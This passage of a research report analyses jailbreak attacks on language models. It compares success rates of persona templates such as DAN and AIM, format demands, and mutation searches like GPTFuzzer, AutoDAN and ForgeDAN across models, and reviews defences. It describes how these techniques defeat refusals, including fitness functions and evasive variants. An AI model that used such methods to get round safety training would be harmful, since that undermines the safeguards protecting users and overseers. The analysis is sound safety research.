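Under mismatched generalization, a variant of a blocked template works because the patch was narrow and the variant differs from the examples the model learned to refuse. Under competing objectives, a variant can succeed by adding more instructions or a stricter format, even if the model has learned to refuse persona templates in general. More varied training examples might not fix this second problem, because the training objectives would still conflict.

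If the patch has gaps in its coverage, unfamiliar wording should be enough to get past it, but if the model's objectives compete, adding demands should help more than rewording. The mutation results suggest competing objectives in Llama-2, where added material helped more than rewording, and gaps in coverage in the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, where rewording alone made many blocked prompts work again.

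*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls this pair of explanations a "prominent hypothesis" and says the reasons for particular failures are poorly understood. The two explanations are hard to separate by experiment. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization by combining techniques that a model resists individually, on the theory that safety training didn't cover the combination. But a combination also puts more pressure on the model, so the competing-objectives explanation would predict the same result.

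### Format demands with and without a character

Wei and colleagues tested format demands separately from personas. They used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, sent each request once per method, and labelled the replies by hand. The table shows how often three models from spring 2023 gave a harmful answer.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
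| Request alone | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Must begin with a gleeful sentence | 22% | 28% | 0% |
| Must begin with "Hello!" | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Must avoid typical refusal phrases | 25% | 28% | 16% |
| AIM (persona) | 75% | 97% | 0% |
| Developer mode (persona) | 53% | 78% | 0% |
| Developer mode with a rant (persona) | 50% | 97% | 9% |
| Evil Confidant (persona) | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Strongest combination, no assigned persona | 94% | 3% | 81% |

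A jailbreak doesn't need a persona. Demands about the form of the reply, including a ban on refusal phrases, succeeded on about a quarter of requests against GPT-4. But GPT-4 gave no harmful answers when Wei and colleagues reversed the ban, so that the prompt invited apologies and disclaimers. The strongest combination used a required opening, the ban on refusal phrases, Base64, restrictions on style and a request for website content. It failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because that model couldn't read Base64.

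The gleeful opening still includes a villain's laugh and a claim not to care any more, so the model may have continued in that character's voice. Replacing it with "Hello!" removes both the voice and the implied agreement to help, so the comparison can't show whether the voice or the agreement mattered.

The four persona templates all came from JailbreakChat, and each requires a label or set phrase before the unsafe reply. AIM's 75% success rate therefore can't be attributed to its Machiavelli persona alone. But the format can't be sufficient by itself, since Evil Confidant also requires a label and never worked on GPT-4 when sent as an ordinary user message.

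Evil Confidant led GPT-4 to give harmful answers to 53% of requests when Wei and colleagues put its instructions in the system prompt, even though GPT-4 reliably refused the same persona when it came from a user. GPT-4 may give more weight to instructions in the system prompt. The difference may also have come from replacing the standard system prompt, which told GPT-4 that it was a helpful assistant. A third possibility is that OpenAI trained the model against this template in user messages. If so, the patch was narrow because it covered only user messages, and rewording the template would not reveal this.

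Claude v1.3 is a counterexample to the idea that developers can only block particular wordings. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, and three of the four persona templates never worked on it. (The paper's text gives a 0% success rate for all the role-play attacks, but its results list 9% for the developer mode with a rant, or three of the 32 requests by this report's calculation.) Anthropic may have patched Claude against personas broadly, or trained it on these particular templates, which were among the most popular on JailbreakChat. Four templates are too few to tell. The protection also made Claude refuse a harmless question about a mythical creature when the question was placed inside the AIM or Evil Confidant template.

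But attacks that assigned no persona worked on Claude more than 80% of the time. If GPTFuzzer's Crossover operator had merged AIM with one of these attacks and the result had worked on Claude, a tester might have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had not blocked the persona strategy.

Later open models show a similar mixture. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tried 35 attack methods on 300 harmful requests. The most effective method was a developer-mode template on Llama-3.1-8B (40% success) and AIM on Ministral-8B (over 90%). On Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B, it was a required opening for the response, and on Gemma-7B it was a request for a titled Wikipedia article.

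The 40% for Llama-3.1-8B is hard to reconcile with Chu and colleagues' finding that such templates succeeded at most 2% of the time on Llama 3.1. The two teams used different requests and judges, but the gap is still a reason to be less confident that Meta had blocked developer-mode templates in general.

### Searches that begin without DAN

AutoDAN partly tests how much the persona contributes. Liu and colleagues started with a simple genetic search from a replacement seed, switched to the DAN seed, then added GPT-4's rewriting and the scoring of individual words. These are the success rates measured with the phrase list, using prompts evolved on Llama-2 for both models.

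| Version of the search | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement seed | 27.3% | 30.2% |
| DAN seed | 41.5% | 45.4% |
| DAN seed and GPT-4 rewriting | 56.2% | 61.9% |
| Full method, with word scoring | 60.8% | 65.8% |

On both models, the replacement seed succeeded about two-thirds as often as the DAN seed (this report's calculation). DAN's particular character and story evidently helped but weren't essential.

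However, the replacement still includes a persona, because an assistant that answers every query is a character without rules, even without a name or story. The experiment therefore compares an elaborate persona with a simple one. A better control would be a seed of the same length that kept the model as its usual assistant and didn't mention answering every query.

Even the thin persona transferred to GPT-3.5 about twice as well as GCG's strings, which contain no persona. But the replacement seed also gave GPT-3.5 a readable instruction to comply, and that instruction, rather than the persona, may explain the better transfer.

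The table also offers some evidence that OpenAI's probable patch against DAN was narrow. The DAN seed's advantage over the replacement was 14 percentage points on Llama-2 and 15 on GPT-3.5 (this report's calculation). If OpenAI had blocked DAN and its close relatives, that advantage should have shrunk on GPT-3.5. A patch against rule-free characters in general should have made variants of both seeds less successful, but both sets worked slightly more often on GPT-3.5 than on Llama-2, where the search had developed them. This evidence rests on only two seeds, and GPT-3.5 may have been the weaker model.

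Gong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Evasive Fuzz Testing-Driven Jailbreaking Attacks against LLMs*, built a fuzzer that starts with no human-written templates. It first tries each question a few times, for instance five, and saves queries by setting aside those already answered successfully. A helper language model then uses three mutation operators to write short prompts tailored to the remaining questions. One judge checks whether the reply contains illegal content, and another checks whether it answers the question.

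Gong and colleagues report success rates of over 90% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 80% on GPT-4 and 74% on Gemini-Pro. With prompts limited to 100 tokens, the rate on GPT-4 was still over 78%. A search can therefore succeed often without starting from a blocked template. When a search that starts from DAN does equally well, its success may come more from the search than from anything retained from DAN.

Personas may still have contributed, because the helper model could have written its own characters into the prompts. The prompts are also tailored to individual questions, so their success shows little about any general strategy.

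Gong and colleagues claim that attacks built on existing templates become less effective once developers have mitigated the originals, which is partly why they avoid such templates. If they are right, blocking a template also weakens its variants, contrary to the assumption behind the narrow-patch argument. But the claim is a reason for their design, and the success of a fuzzer that starts without templates can't confirm it.

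### A character without permission to break rules

The effect of a character is easier to see when the prompt doesn't also suspend the rules. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, comes close to meeting that condition. They took descriptions of 35 characters from novels and films and had GPT-4o remove names, appearance and background, leaving only personality traits. A genetic algorithm then evolved the descriptions over 40 generations. Each generation, it made five new personas by merging pairs and five by rewriting, expanding or shortening existing ones, then kept the 35 that drew the fewest refusals on 200 test prompts.

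The persona that worked best on GPT-4o-mini is cheeky, whimsical and fond of laughing at itself. The best one for GPT-4o is a wandering poet. Neither tells the model to ignore its rules or to answer harmful questions. Zhang and colleagues put each persona in the system prompt and tested it on the 520 AdvBench requests, both alone and combined with PAP, a persuasion attack that rewrites a request to give it a respectable purpose, such as research into public safety.

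| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini: refusals | GPT-4o-mini: harmful answers | GPT-4o: refusals | GPT-4o: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 98.7% | 4.8% | 99.2% | 3.7% |
| Persona | 1.3% | 5.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Persuasion | 59.8% | 48.1% | 57.7% | 54.6% |
| Persona and persuasion | 0.8% | 68.1% | 0.8% | 71.2% |

The personas almost eliminated refusals but hardly increased harmful answers. The model stayed in character and changed the subject instead of refusing. In one published example, it answered a request about identity theft with jokes and advice on protecting passwords. A refusal classifier had guided the search for personas, so the search found ones that led the model to decline in a different style.

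Errors by the judge don't seem to explain this. GPT-4o-mini classified the answers as harmful or harmless, and when Zhang and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 49 of 50 harmful verdicts and 46 of 50 harmless ones. If the same error rates applied to the persona's results on GPT-4o-mini, where 5.0% of answers were judged harmful, the true share would be about 12% (this report's calculation). That would still be much smaller than the fall in refusals.

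A persona can stop a model from saying it refuses without getting it to provide anything harmful. In a template such as DAN, the persona might remove the apology while another part of the template gets the model to answer.

When Zhang and colleagues added a persona to the persuasion attack, harmful answers rose by 20 points on GPT-4o-mini and 17 on GPT-4o, although the same personas had added less than one point alone. The researchers suggest that the persona weakens refusal and makes the model more vulnerable to other attacks. Persuasion gives the model a respectable reason to provide the information, and the persona may then make it less likely to decline.

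Even when the persona was combined with the persuasion attack, most of the refusals that disappeared did not become harmful answers. On GPT-4o-mini, adding the persona lowered the refusal rate by 59 percentage points but raised the rate of harmful answers by only 20. On GPT-4o, the changes were 57 and 17 points (this report's calculations).

The additional harmful answers may also have been mild. GPT-4o-mini rated every reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Adding the persona to the persuasion attack raised the average rating from 3.10 to 3.13 on GPT-4o-mini but lowered it from 3.30 to 3.14 on GPT-4o. If the new harmful answers had been as serious as the old ones and the rest had stayed the same, both averages should have risen clearly. Perhaps the personas also made some answers vaguer or more playful.

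When Zhang and colleagues selected personas for eliciting harmful answers instead of for reducing refusals, the winner was cunning, manipulative and hungry for power. On 1,200 prompts from the TrustLLM benchmark, it raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful answers from 22.5% to 45.1%, compared with 28.8% for the cheeky persona. The published text of the cunning persona doesn't suspend the rules either, so a character's personality can apparently increase harmful answers.

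The persona may not be the only cause, because the TrustLLM prompts were already jailbreak prompts and used other techniques. The judge was also told to check whether a reply was harmful or offensive, so it might flag a character's veiled threats even if the reply gave no dangerous information. Adding the cunning persona didn't help the persuasion attack, which produced harmful answers to 44.1% of the TrustLLM prompts without it and 43.7% with it.

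### Refusal as a habit of the assistant character

The persona strategy has its own explanation, which overlaps with competing objectives. Developers teach a model to refuse while training it to play the helpful assistant, so the refusals may be tied to that character. When a prompt assigns another role, the model produces what the new character would plausibly say, and a villain would seldom refuse a harmful request. If this is right, premise 4 is true of templates that rely on a new role, and a patch that taught the assistant to reject DAN might not work against other characters.

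If this explanation is right, even a harmless character should weaken refusals, and the model's behavior after that should depend on the character's personality. The second prediction fits Zhang and colleagues' results, in which the model evaded questions when given the cheeky persona and gave more harmful answers when given the cunning one.

The results support the first prediction less well. Before any evolution, the best of the 35 characters reduced refusals of AdvBench requests to 47.5% on GPT-4o-mini, but only to 93.7% on GPT-4o. If GPT-4o refused only as the assistant, many of these characters should have stopped it from refusing. The algorithm had to search for 40 generations to find a character that almost always stopped it.

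The search largely found a style. Among the 35 personas in the GPT-4o-mini population, those specifying short sentences rose from one to 29, and those specifying self-deprecating humour rose from three to 23. On GPT-4o, self-deprecating humour rose from three to 30. Competing objectives can explain why this style would help without any change of character, because a formal refusal is an unlikely continuation in a jokey style. Wei and colleagues got GPT-4 to give harmful answers to 22% of requests with style rules alone, such as a ban on long words. The poet persona also bars GPT-4o from revealing that it is a language model, which rules out a common way of beginning a refusal.

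The position of the persona also matters. Zhang and colleagues tested the 35 starting characters on GPT-4o-mini and found that the lowest refusal rate was 47.5% with the persona in the system prompt, 62.7% with it at the beginning of the user's message and 84.8% with it at the end. This would fit the idea that the system prompt establishes who the model is, since a character placed there should then displace the assistant most fully. Zhang and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that training data usually puts persona instructions in the system prompt or at the start of a conversation.

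They also tested three defences, measured by the share of AdvBench requests that the model refused.

| Defence against the persona | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Reminder to be a helpful assistant and avoid bad personas | 5.0% | 48.5% |
| Paraphrase of the persona by GPT-4o | 30.2% | 26.7% |
| Instructions to put safety first | 18.5% | 16.2% |

The reminder is the most relevant to the assistant explanation. It restored about half of GPT-4o's refusals but almost none of GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o may have returned to the assistant character, or it may only have followed an explicit instruction about bad personas better than the smaller model did.

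Paraphrasing the persona preserved roughly 70% of its original effect on refusals on both models (this report's calculation), so most of the effect came from the character or style that the paraphrase kept, rather than the exact wording. But these tests measured only refusals, and the personas alone had produced few additional harmful answers for the paraphrase to prevent. A more useful test would have measured harmful answers when the persona was combined with persuasion.

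Zhang and colleagues looked inside a model only once, in a case study of Llama-3.1-8B. They used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, to see which words mattered most when someone asked for a tool to produce fake reviews. Without a persona, the top words came from the request and included "fake", but with the cheeky persona they came from the persona's style instructions. They conclude that the persona draws the model's attention away from sensitive words.

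One request can't establish that the persona is what defeats the refusal. Any long system prompt adds words that could compete for attention, and the case study has no neutral prompt of similar length for comparison. Llama-3.1-8B is also an awkward choice, because it still refused 87.5% of AdvBench requests with this persona. If the shift in attention explains why a model stops refusing, that shift should be rare or weak when Llama kept refusing.

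Kirch and colleagues provide broader evidence from models' internal activations, though they did not test personas separately. They trained probes, which are small classifiers applied to these activations, to predict from the prompt whether a jailbreak would succeed. On attack methods included in the training data, the best probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the five models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. On methods left out of the training data, average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe.

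They then altered the activations to test whether these features affect behaviour. Average compliance with 100 plain harmful requests rose from 21% to 41% when they pushed the activations towards what a probe associated with successful jailbreaks, and fell to about 5% when they pushed the other way. The features therefore influence whether the model complies, though many seem specific to particular attacks.

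The probes' poor transfer to unseen methods is evidence against a single mechanism behind all jailbreaks, although Kirch and colleagues note that the probes may have missed a shared feature. Persona templates could still share a mechanism, since a probe trained on AIM might detect developer mode but fail on an encoded request. Results for persona methods as a group would show whether they resemble each other more than attacks without a persona.

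Testing the assistant explanation requires a more specific intervention. Researchers could record a model's activations when it answers as the ordinary assistant and when it plays many other characters, including harmless ones, and find how the two sets differ. They could then use that difference to push the model back towards the assistant during different attacks. If refusal is tied to the assistant character, this should block AIM and developer mode much more than attacks that dictate the opening of the response or encode the request in Base64. If it blocked all of them equally, it might only have made the model more cautious.

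## How mutated templates fare against later models

The original experiments used models from 2023. Developers have since released several generations of models, and their safety patches may be broader. The published evidence on these later models is mixed, partly because few tests repeated the search that made GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN successful.

### Where AutoDAN's prompts transferred

The AutoDAN paper contains early signs that mutated templates have limits. In a transfer test, Liu and colleagues evolved prompts on one model, then tried them on other models without further search. The table shows how often the prompts succeeded on AdvBench requests, measured with the list of refusal phrases.

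| Prompts evolved on | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 97.7% | 70.6% | 6.4% | 70.8% | not reported |
| Guanaco-7B | 73.7% | 98.5% | 6.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 72.9% | 73.1% | 60.8% | 65.8% | 0.8% |

Llama-2's prompts worked well on every model except GPT-4, where they succeeded on about four of the 520 requests (this report's calculation). The phrase list used to detect successes probably missed some. If it caught only a third of them, as a similar list did in Yu and colleagues' test, the true rate on GPT-4 would still be about 2%.

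Prompts that AutoDAN developed on the two weaker open models did badly on Llama-2, probably because AutoDAN stops at the first reply without a refusal phrase. Vicuna gives such a reply early, so the prompts developed on it are only as strong as Vicuna required.

The Llama-2 column also shows that a failed transfer isn't evidence of a broad patch. About 94% of Vicuna's prompts failed there, but when Liu and colleagues ran the search on Llama-2 itself, it succeeded on 61% of requests. They didn't run it on GPT-4, and couldn't have in the same way, because AutoDAN needs the target's internal probabilities. The 0.8% figure therefore doesn't rule out that a search on GPT-4 would have done much better.

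The result is still some evidence about coverage, because the search had not selected these prompts for their success on GPT-4, which avoids the usual bias towards variants that work on the target. GPT-4 refused roughly 99% of them. But a different persona template, AIM, had succeeded on 75% of Wei and colleagues' harmful requests on a GPT-4 model that spring. GPT-4 may have covered prompts derived from DAN much better than other personas, or OpenAI may have improved it between the two tests.

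### GPTFuzzer's five best templates

GPTFuzzer's templates transferred much better, in an experiment designed for transfer. Yu and colleagues ran the search on ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B at the same time, using 100 questions and 80,000 queries. A new template joined the pool only if it worked on at least one question on each of the three models. They then tried the five best templates on 100 new questions and on models the search had never queried.

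At least one of the five templates worked on over 90% of questions for Claude 2, about 95% for Google's PaLM 2, and over 60% for GPT-4 and Google's Bard. The rate was around 80% for Llama-2-70B-Chat, a much larger relative of the model used in the search. Yu and colleagues suggest that using more templates, or running the search directly on the commercial models, could raise these rates.

GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN tested GPT-4 very differently, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. GPTFuzzer had five attempts per question, whereas AutoDAN had one. GPTFuzzer's combined success rate was 60%, so its average template could have succeeded on anywhere from 12% of questions, if no two templates worked on the same one, to 60%, if they all worked on the same ones (this report's calculation). GPTFuzzer also chose templates that had worked on three models, including one from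 OpenAI, whereas AutoDAN fitted each prompt to one request on one model. The questions and judges differed too.

Even a success rate of 12% per attempt would be far too high for a patch that refuses nearly all variants. But it isn't clear that the developers had patched these models against the seeds. Yu and colleagues also tried the five best human-written templates, which had the second-highest success rates on the commercial models, after GPTFuzzer's own. Some of the originals evidently still worked. GPTFuzzer's transfer results show that the models were vulnerable in 2023, but not that they had resisted the seeds before failing against the variants.

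### One template and one attempt

By 2025, researchers were using GPTFuzzer as a standard baseline for newer attacks, often in a reduced form. Zhang and colleagues, whose evolved personas nearly eliminated refusals, tested only the best template GPTFuzzer had found on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, with one attempt per request. The template announces a special testing mode and asks for two labelled answers, one from an AI aligned with human values and one from an unaligned AI.

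| Model and test set | Refusals, without → with template | Harmful answers, without → with template | Average harm score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AdvBench | 98.7% → 97.1% | 4.8% → 10.2% | 1.10 → 1.15 |
| GPT-4o, AdvBench | 99.2% → 99.8% | 3.7% → 10.4% | 1.10 → 1.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini, TrustLLM | 84.8% → 92.8% | 22.5% → 47.9% | 1.57 → 1.59 |
| GPT-4o, TrustLLM | 90.9% → 95.4% | 25.7% → 43.1% | 1.38 → 1.34 |

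On the plain requests of AdvBench, GPTFuzzer's template added only five to seven percentage points to the rate of harmful answers. Its success rate on TrustLLM was 43% to 48%, more than four times as high as on AdvBench, but the TrustLLM prompts are already jailbreaks, so the template was wrapped around another attack. The models gave harmful answers to about a quarter of those prompts even without the template, so the TrustLLM results can't be attributed to it alone.

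Even the increase in harmful answers on TrustLLM is doubtful. Refusals and harmful answers add up to about 141% on GPT-4o-mini, so at least 41% of the replies must have counted as both (this report's calculation). This can happen when the aligned half of a reply refuses and the unaligned half gives the harmful content. But if the extra harmful answers had gone from the lowest harm score to even a middling 3, the average harm score would have risen by about half a point. It rose by 0.02 on GPT-4o-mini and fell slightly on GPT-4o.

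Most of the extra answers were therefore probably mild or wrongly flagged. The judge's input included both the request and the reply, so harmful text in the request may sometimes have triggered a flag. Zhang and colleagues' manual check of the judge doesn't settle this, because their random sample may have included few replies to requests that used GPTFuzzer's template.

The 60% success rate on GPT-4 in 2023 allowed five templates per question, so comparing it with the 10% on GPT-4o doesn't show that OpenAI closed most of the gap. Five templates that each worked 10% of the time, independently, would together succeed on 41% of requests (this report's calculation). Zhang and colleagues excluded repeated attempts from every method to compare them fairly. This removes the feedback GPTFuzzer uses to find better templates, so the result is a better estimate of how often GPT-4o refuses one known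 template than of how well it would withstand a search.

Repeated attempts remained effective against models of this generation. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, Best-of-N Jailbreaking, which randomly changes a prompt, such as by shuffling or altering capital letters, until a version gets a harmful reply. It achieved high success rates against leading models, including GPT-4o. The method doesn't depend on a persona, so it isn't evidence about persona patches in particular, but it shows that a low success rate on a single attempt may offer little protection against someone who can try thousands of times.

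### A new search on newer open models

A more recent program, ForgeDAN, repeats the search. *FORGEDAN* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an improvement on AutoDAN that needs only the target's replies. The program starts from one seed template and makes ten variants by introducing typos, replacing words with synonyms or rearranging sentences, then discards any whose meaning has moved too far from the seed's.

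Each remaining variant goes to the target model with the harmful request. The program compares the reply with a reference example of a harmful answer by turning both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measuring the angle between them. The fitness of a template *t* for a request *g* is

F(t, g) = cos(E(M(t, g)), E(r)),

where M(t, g) is the model's reply, r is the reference answer and E converts text into numbers. A reply can therefore score well even if it uses different words from the reference. Two classifiers then check the reply to the best variant. One decides whether the model complied and the other whether the content was harmful, and both must say yes for the attack to count as a success. If it fails, the program keeps the two best variants, replaces the other eight and tries again, for at most five rounds.

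Cheng and colleagues tested four models on AdvBench, including TranSpec-13B, their name for a proprietary model trained for a specialized field. They also reused each finished prompt from the search on requests it was not developed for.

| Model | Unaltered DAN | AutoDAN | AutoDAN, other requests | ForgeDAN | ForgeDAN, other requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.4% | 16.5% | 14.4% | 58.7% | 61.5% |
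| Gemma-2-9B | 23.7% | 11.4% | 23.7% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6% | 26.5% | 62.9% | 87.5% | 87.1% |
| TranSpec-13B | 41.0% | 44.6% | 43.5% | 55.0% | 54.2% |

If ForgeDAN's results are right, they support the narrow-patch argument better than GPTFuzzer's do. ForgeDAN makes mostly superficial changes and checks that the meaning stays close to the seed. When Cheng and colleagues allowed only synonym replacement, success rates still ranged from 56% to 98%. Replacing words with synonyms is much less likely to introduce a second technique than the operators that worked best for GPTFuzzer on Llama-2.

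ForgeDAN also needs few attempts. It tests at most 42 different variants per request, and the classifiers check at most five replies. If every checked reply had the same chance of success, that chance would have to be about 16% on DeepSeek-V3 and 56% on Gemma 2 to produce the reported totals. All these figures are this report's calculations. The checked replies come from the best variants in each round, not typical ones, but a broad patch should have stopped most of them. A judge that made occasional random mistakes could not produce such high rates in five checks.

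The DeepSeek-V3 results come closest to showing that a safety patch was narrow, because unaltered DAN rarely worked on the model while ForgeDAN succeeded on more than half of the requests. AIM still worked on it in Chu and colleagues' test, so DeepSeek had not blocked persona templates in general. However, evidence that DAN worked on an earlier version of the model is missing, so its low success rate could reflect a weak prompt rather than a patch. Unaltered DAN still worked for a substantial share of requests on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, so their developers had at most partly patched it.

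There are also reasons to doubt the experiment, which may exaggerate ForgeDAN's advantage over AutoDAN. AutoDAN is supposed to improve a DAN prompt, yet it did worse than unaltered DAN on two of the four models. On Qwen2.5, its prompts succeeded more than twice as often on other requests as on the ones they had been developed for. A search that fits prompts to particular requests should succeed more often on those requests, as AutoDAN did in Liu and colleagues' original test.

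ForgeDAN's own results raise a similar problem. When Cheng and colleagues replaced its fitness measure with one like AutoDAN's, success on Gemma 2 fell to 5.8%, below the 23.7% for unaltered DAN. The published algorithm returns the original seed when a search fails. If the final score included that seed's successes, the seed must have been much weaker than the DAN prompt in the table, and part of ForgeDAN's success would come from strengthening a poor template. If the score counted only successes found during the search, the low figure would not be surprising. Cheng and colleagues also don't report how often their two classifiers agree with human judgments, which matters because those classifiers decide both when the search stops and whether it has succeeded.

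### A model that resisted AutoDAN

AutoDAN did far worse against a newer model in *CRaFT* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which used it as a comparison for a different kind of attack that changes a model's internal activations. The paper tested Gemma-3-1B-it, a small open model from Google, on four sets of harmful requests. A safety classifier called Llama Guard 4 judged the replies.

Without any attack, the model gave harmful answers to 6.7% of requests on average across the four sets. With AutoDAN, the average fell to 3.8%, and the rate was lower on every set. A second judge, based on StrongREJECT's criteria, also gave the AutoDAN replies lower scores. Kim and colleagues suggest that recent models refuse more firmly when they detect known jailbreak patterns. Chu and colleagues found the same effect with unaltered templates on Llama 3, so the AutoDAN result could mean that a developer's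 protection now extends to mutated versions.

The model seems to have refused requests that it was able to answer. When Kim and colleagues changed a single internal feature connected with refusal, the average rate of harmful answers rose to 57.4%. A long template could still have confused such a small model, which has about a billion parameters, compared with seven billion for the Llama-2 model in the original experiments.

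AutoDAN may also have been optimizing for the wrong opening. It targets a phrase such as "Sure, here is", which suited the models of 2023, but Gemma 3 tends to begin differently. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of about 83,000 adversarial prompts, "I" and "Okay" made up 70% of the model's first words. Adding "Sure" and dozens of other common openings raised this only to 76%. If Gemma 3 rarely starts with "Sure" even when it complies, AutoDAN's score would be a poor guide to which variants were close to succeeding. Rerunning the search with "Okay" as the target opening would test this explanation.

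The results on Gemma 2 are a further reason for caution, because AutoDAN succeeded on only 11% of requests but ForgeDAN succeeded on 98%. A model that resists one search may be vulnerable to a better one, just as Llama-2 resisted prompts from Vicuna but not prompts evolved on Llama-2 itself. Kim and colleagues' result is good evidence that AutoDAN, as they ran it, no longer works on this model. Showing that the protection covers persona variants in general would require a test with ForgeDAN or another stronger search.

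### Combining techniques without a search

Bugnot and colleagues wrote 12 simple ways of altering a prompt, including paraphrase, translation, fictional framing and assigning a role. They applied all 132 ordered pairs of these to the 520 AdvBench requests and tested the results on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek, which makes about 206,000 tests by this report's calculation. Because they chose the pairs in advance, failures counted as much as successes, which avoids some of the bias of a search.

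A pair of alterations was complete if both were still recognizable in the final prompt, and valid if it succeeded more often than either alteration alone. Only a small number of pairs were valid. In the others, sometimes the second alteration removed the first, as might happen if a paraphrase turned a role-play instruction back into a plain request, and sometimes the two interfered with each other.

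Combination therefore seems a poor strategy on average. This is compatible with the success of GPTFuzzer's Crossover operator, because the search discards combinations that fail. Bugnot and colleagues also found that newer models were generally more resistant than older ones but still vulnerable to certain pairs of alterations, and that the pairs that worked depended on the model. This is consistent with defences that have improved but remain incomplete. The results don't directly measure how well defences cover persona templates, because most of the 12 alterations don't assign a character.

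### Refusals by the model and blocks by a filter

On commercial systems, a jailbreak may fail because of a filter outside the model. When Liu and colleagues discuss AutoDAN's failure on GPT-4, they mention content filtering as one of the protections on OpenAI's services. The attack's 0.8% success rate could mean that GPT-4 had learned to refuse the prompts or that a filter had caught them. GPTFuzzer tested Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Bard through the companies' websites, where extra safeguards may also have been active.

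An answer can be blocked by the model itself or by a separate filter, and it makes little difference to the user which one does it. Both count as patches in the broad sense, but they can fail on different variants. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that rejects text that is unusually hard for a language model to predict. On Llama-2, it reduced the success rate of GCG's mostly meaningless strings from 45% to zero, but left AutoDAN's at 61% because AutoDAN's prompts read like ordinary prose. The model itself did not change, so all of the improvement against GCG came from the filter.

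The tests on Gemma and Llama-2 are easier to interpret because researchers can run these models themselves without a company's filter, so the tests measure the models' own refusals. For commercial models, a fair comparison would run the same model with its filters on and off, which usually requires the developer's cooperation.

None of these studies reports a mutation search on a closed frontier model released in 2025 or 2026. The newest closed models with a GPTFuzzer result are GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and that result comes from one fixed template. ForgeDAN and the later AutoDAN tests used open models and one specialized proprietary model. Their scores can't be assumed to hold for current commercial systems, which have different training and often additional filters.

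## Defences trained on variants of known jailbreaks

If safety patches are narrow because developers trained on too few wordings, training on more wordings should broaden them. Researchers can test this by training a defence on some variants of a jailbreak and measuring how often it blocks variants it wasn't trained on. Several teams have done this since 2023, but seldom with persona templates.

### The defences in the AutoDAN paper

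Liu and colleagues tested two defences on Vicuna-7B with 100 AdvBench requests, using the list of refusal phrases to judge whether each attack succeeded. The table shows each attack's success rate.

| Attack | No defence | Paraphrased prompts | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 97% | 68% | 93% |
| GCG | 97% | 6% | 94% |

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. It made almost no difference here, and a drop of four requests in 100 could easily be chance. The method Liu and colleagues used doesn't train on variants of DAN, so the result doesn't show that safety training can't cover them.

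The method comes from *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023). Adversarial training normally creates new attacks at every step, but Jain and colleagues considered this infeasible for language models because a single GCG string could take hours to make. Instead, they used harmful prompts that people had written while testing other models, paired each with a stock refusal, and made them 20% of the training examples. The prompts come from a dataset that predates ChatGPT, so DAN can't have been among them.

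The training also barely taught the model to refuse plain harmful requests. In Jain and colleagues' own test, a model trained without the harmful prompts answered 95% of plain harmful requests, and one trained with them answered 94%. Their best version answered 89%, or 95% with a GCG string attached. If a model hasn't learned to refuse plain harmful requests, its failure to refuse them inside a persona template is weak evidence about how well refusals generalize.

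A better test would be to train Vicuna on AutoDAN's own prompts. AutoDAN took about 12 minutes per request on one A100 graphics processor, so generating 1,000 training prompts would take about 200 hours (this report's calculation), which is practical for a fixed training set.

However, a model trained on these prompts might learn to recognize one template and little else, because the prompts are so similar. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) measured how similar in meaning AutoDAN's successful prompts were on four open models. The average similarity was between 0.95 and 0.97, where 1 means identical and the paper counts prompts as distinct only below 0.75. AutoDAN almost never found a second distinct attack for the same request. Variants this similar have probably kept the strategy of their seed, which supports premise 2.

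The paraphrasing defence has GPT-3.5 reword each prompt before Vicuna receives it, so it also tests whether AutoDAN's prompts depend on their exact wording. By this report's calculation, about 70% of AutoDAN's successful prompts still worked after rewording, assuming no failed prompt became successful. Most of GCG's prompts stopped working because the paraphraser usually dropped the meaningless string. Most AutoDAN prompts therefore didn't need their exact wording, but Vicuna had no strong patch against DAN to begin with.

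### A filter trained on generated variants

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether training on more variants makes a defence broader. They imagined a developer who notices a new jailbreak, generates many similar ones and quickly trains a filter on them.

They used six jailbreak strategies:

- an attacking model rewrites the request repeatedly until it works
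- the prompt hides the request in a table or program for the model to complete
- the user tells the model to add a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing
- the prompt contains many examples of a model complying
- the conversation leads up to the request gradually
- the user writes the request in a cipher

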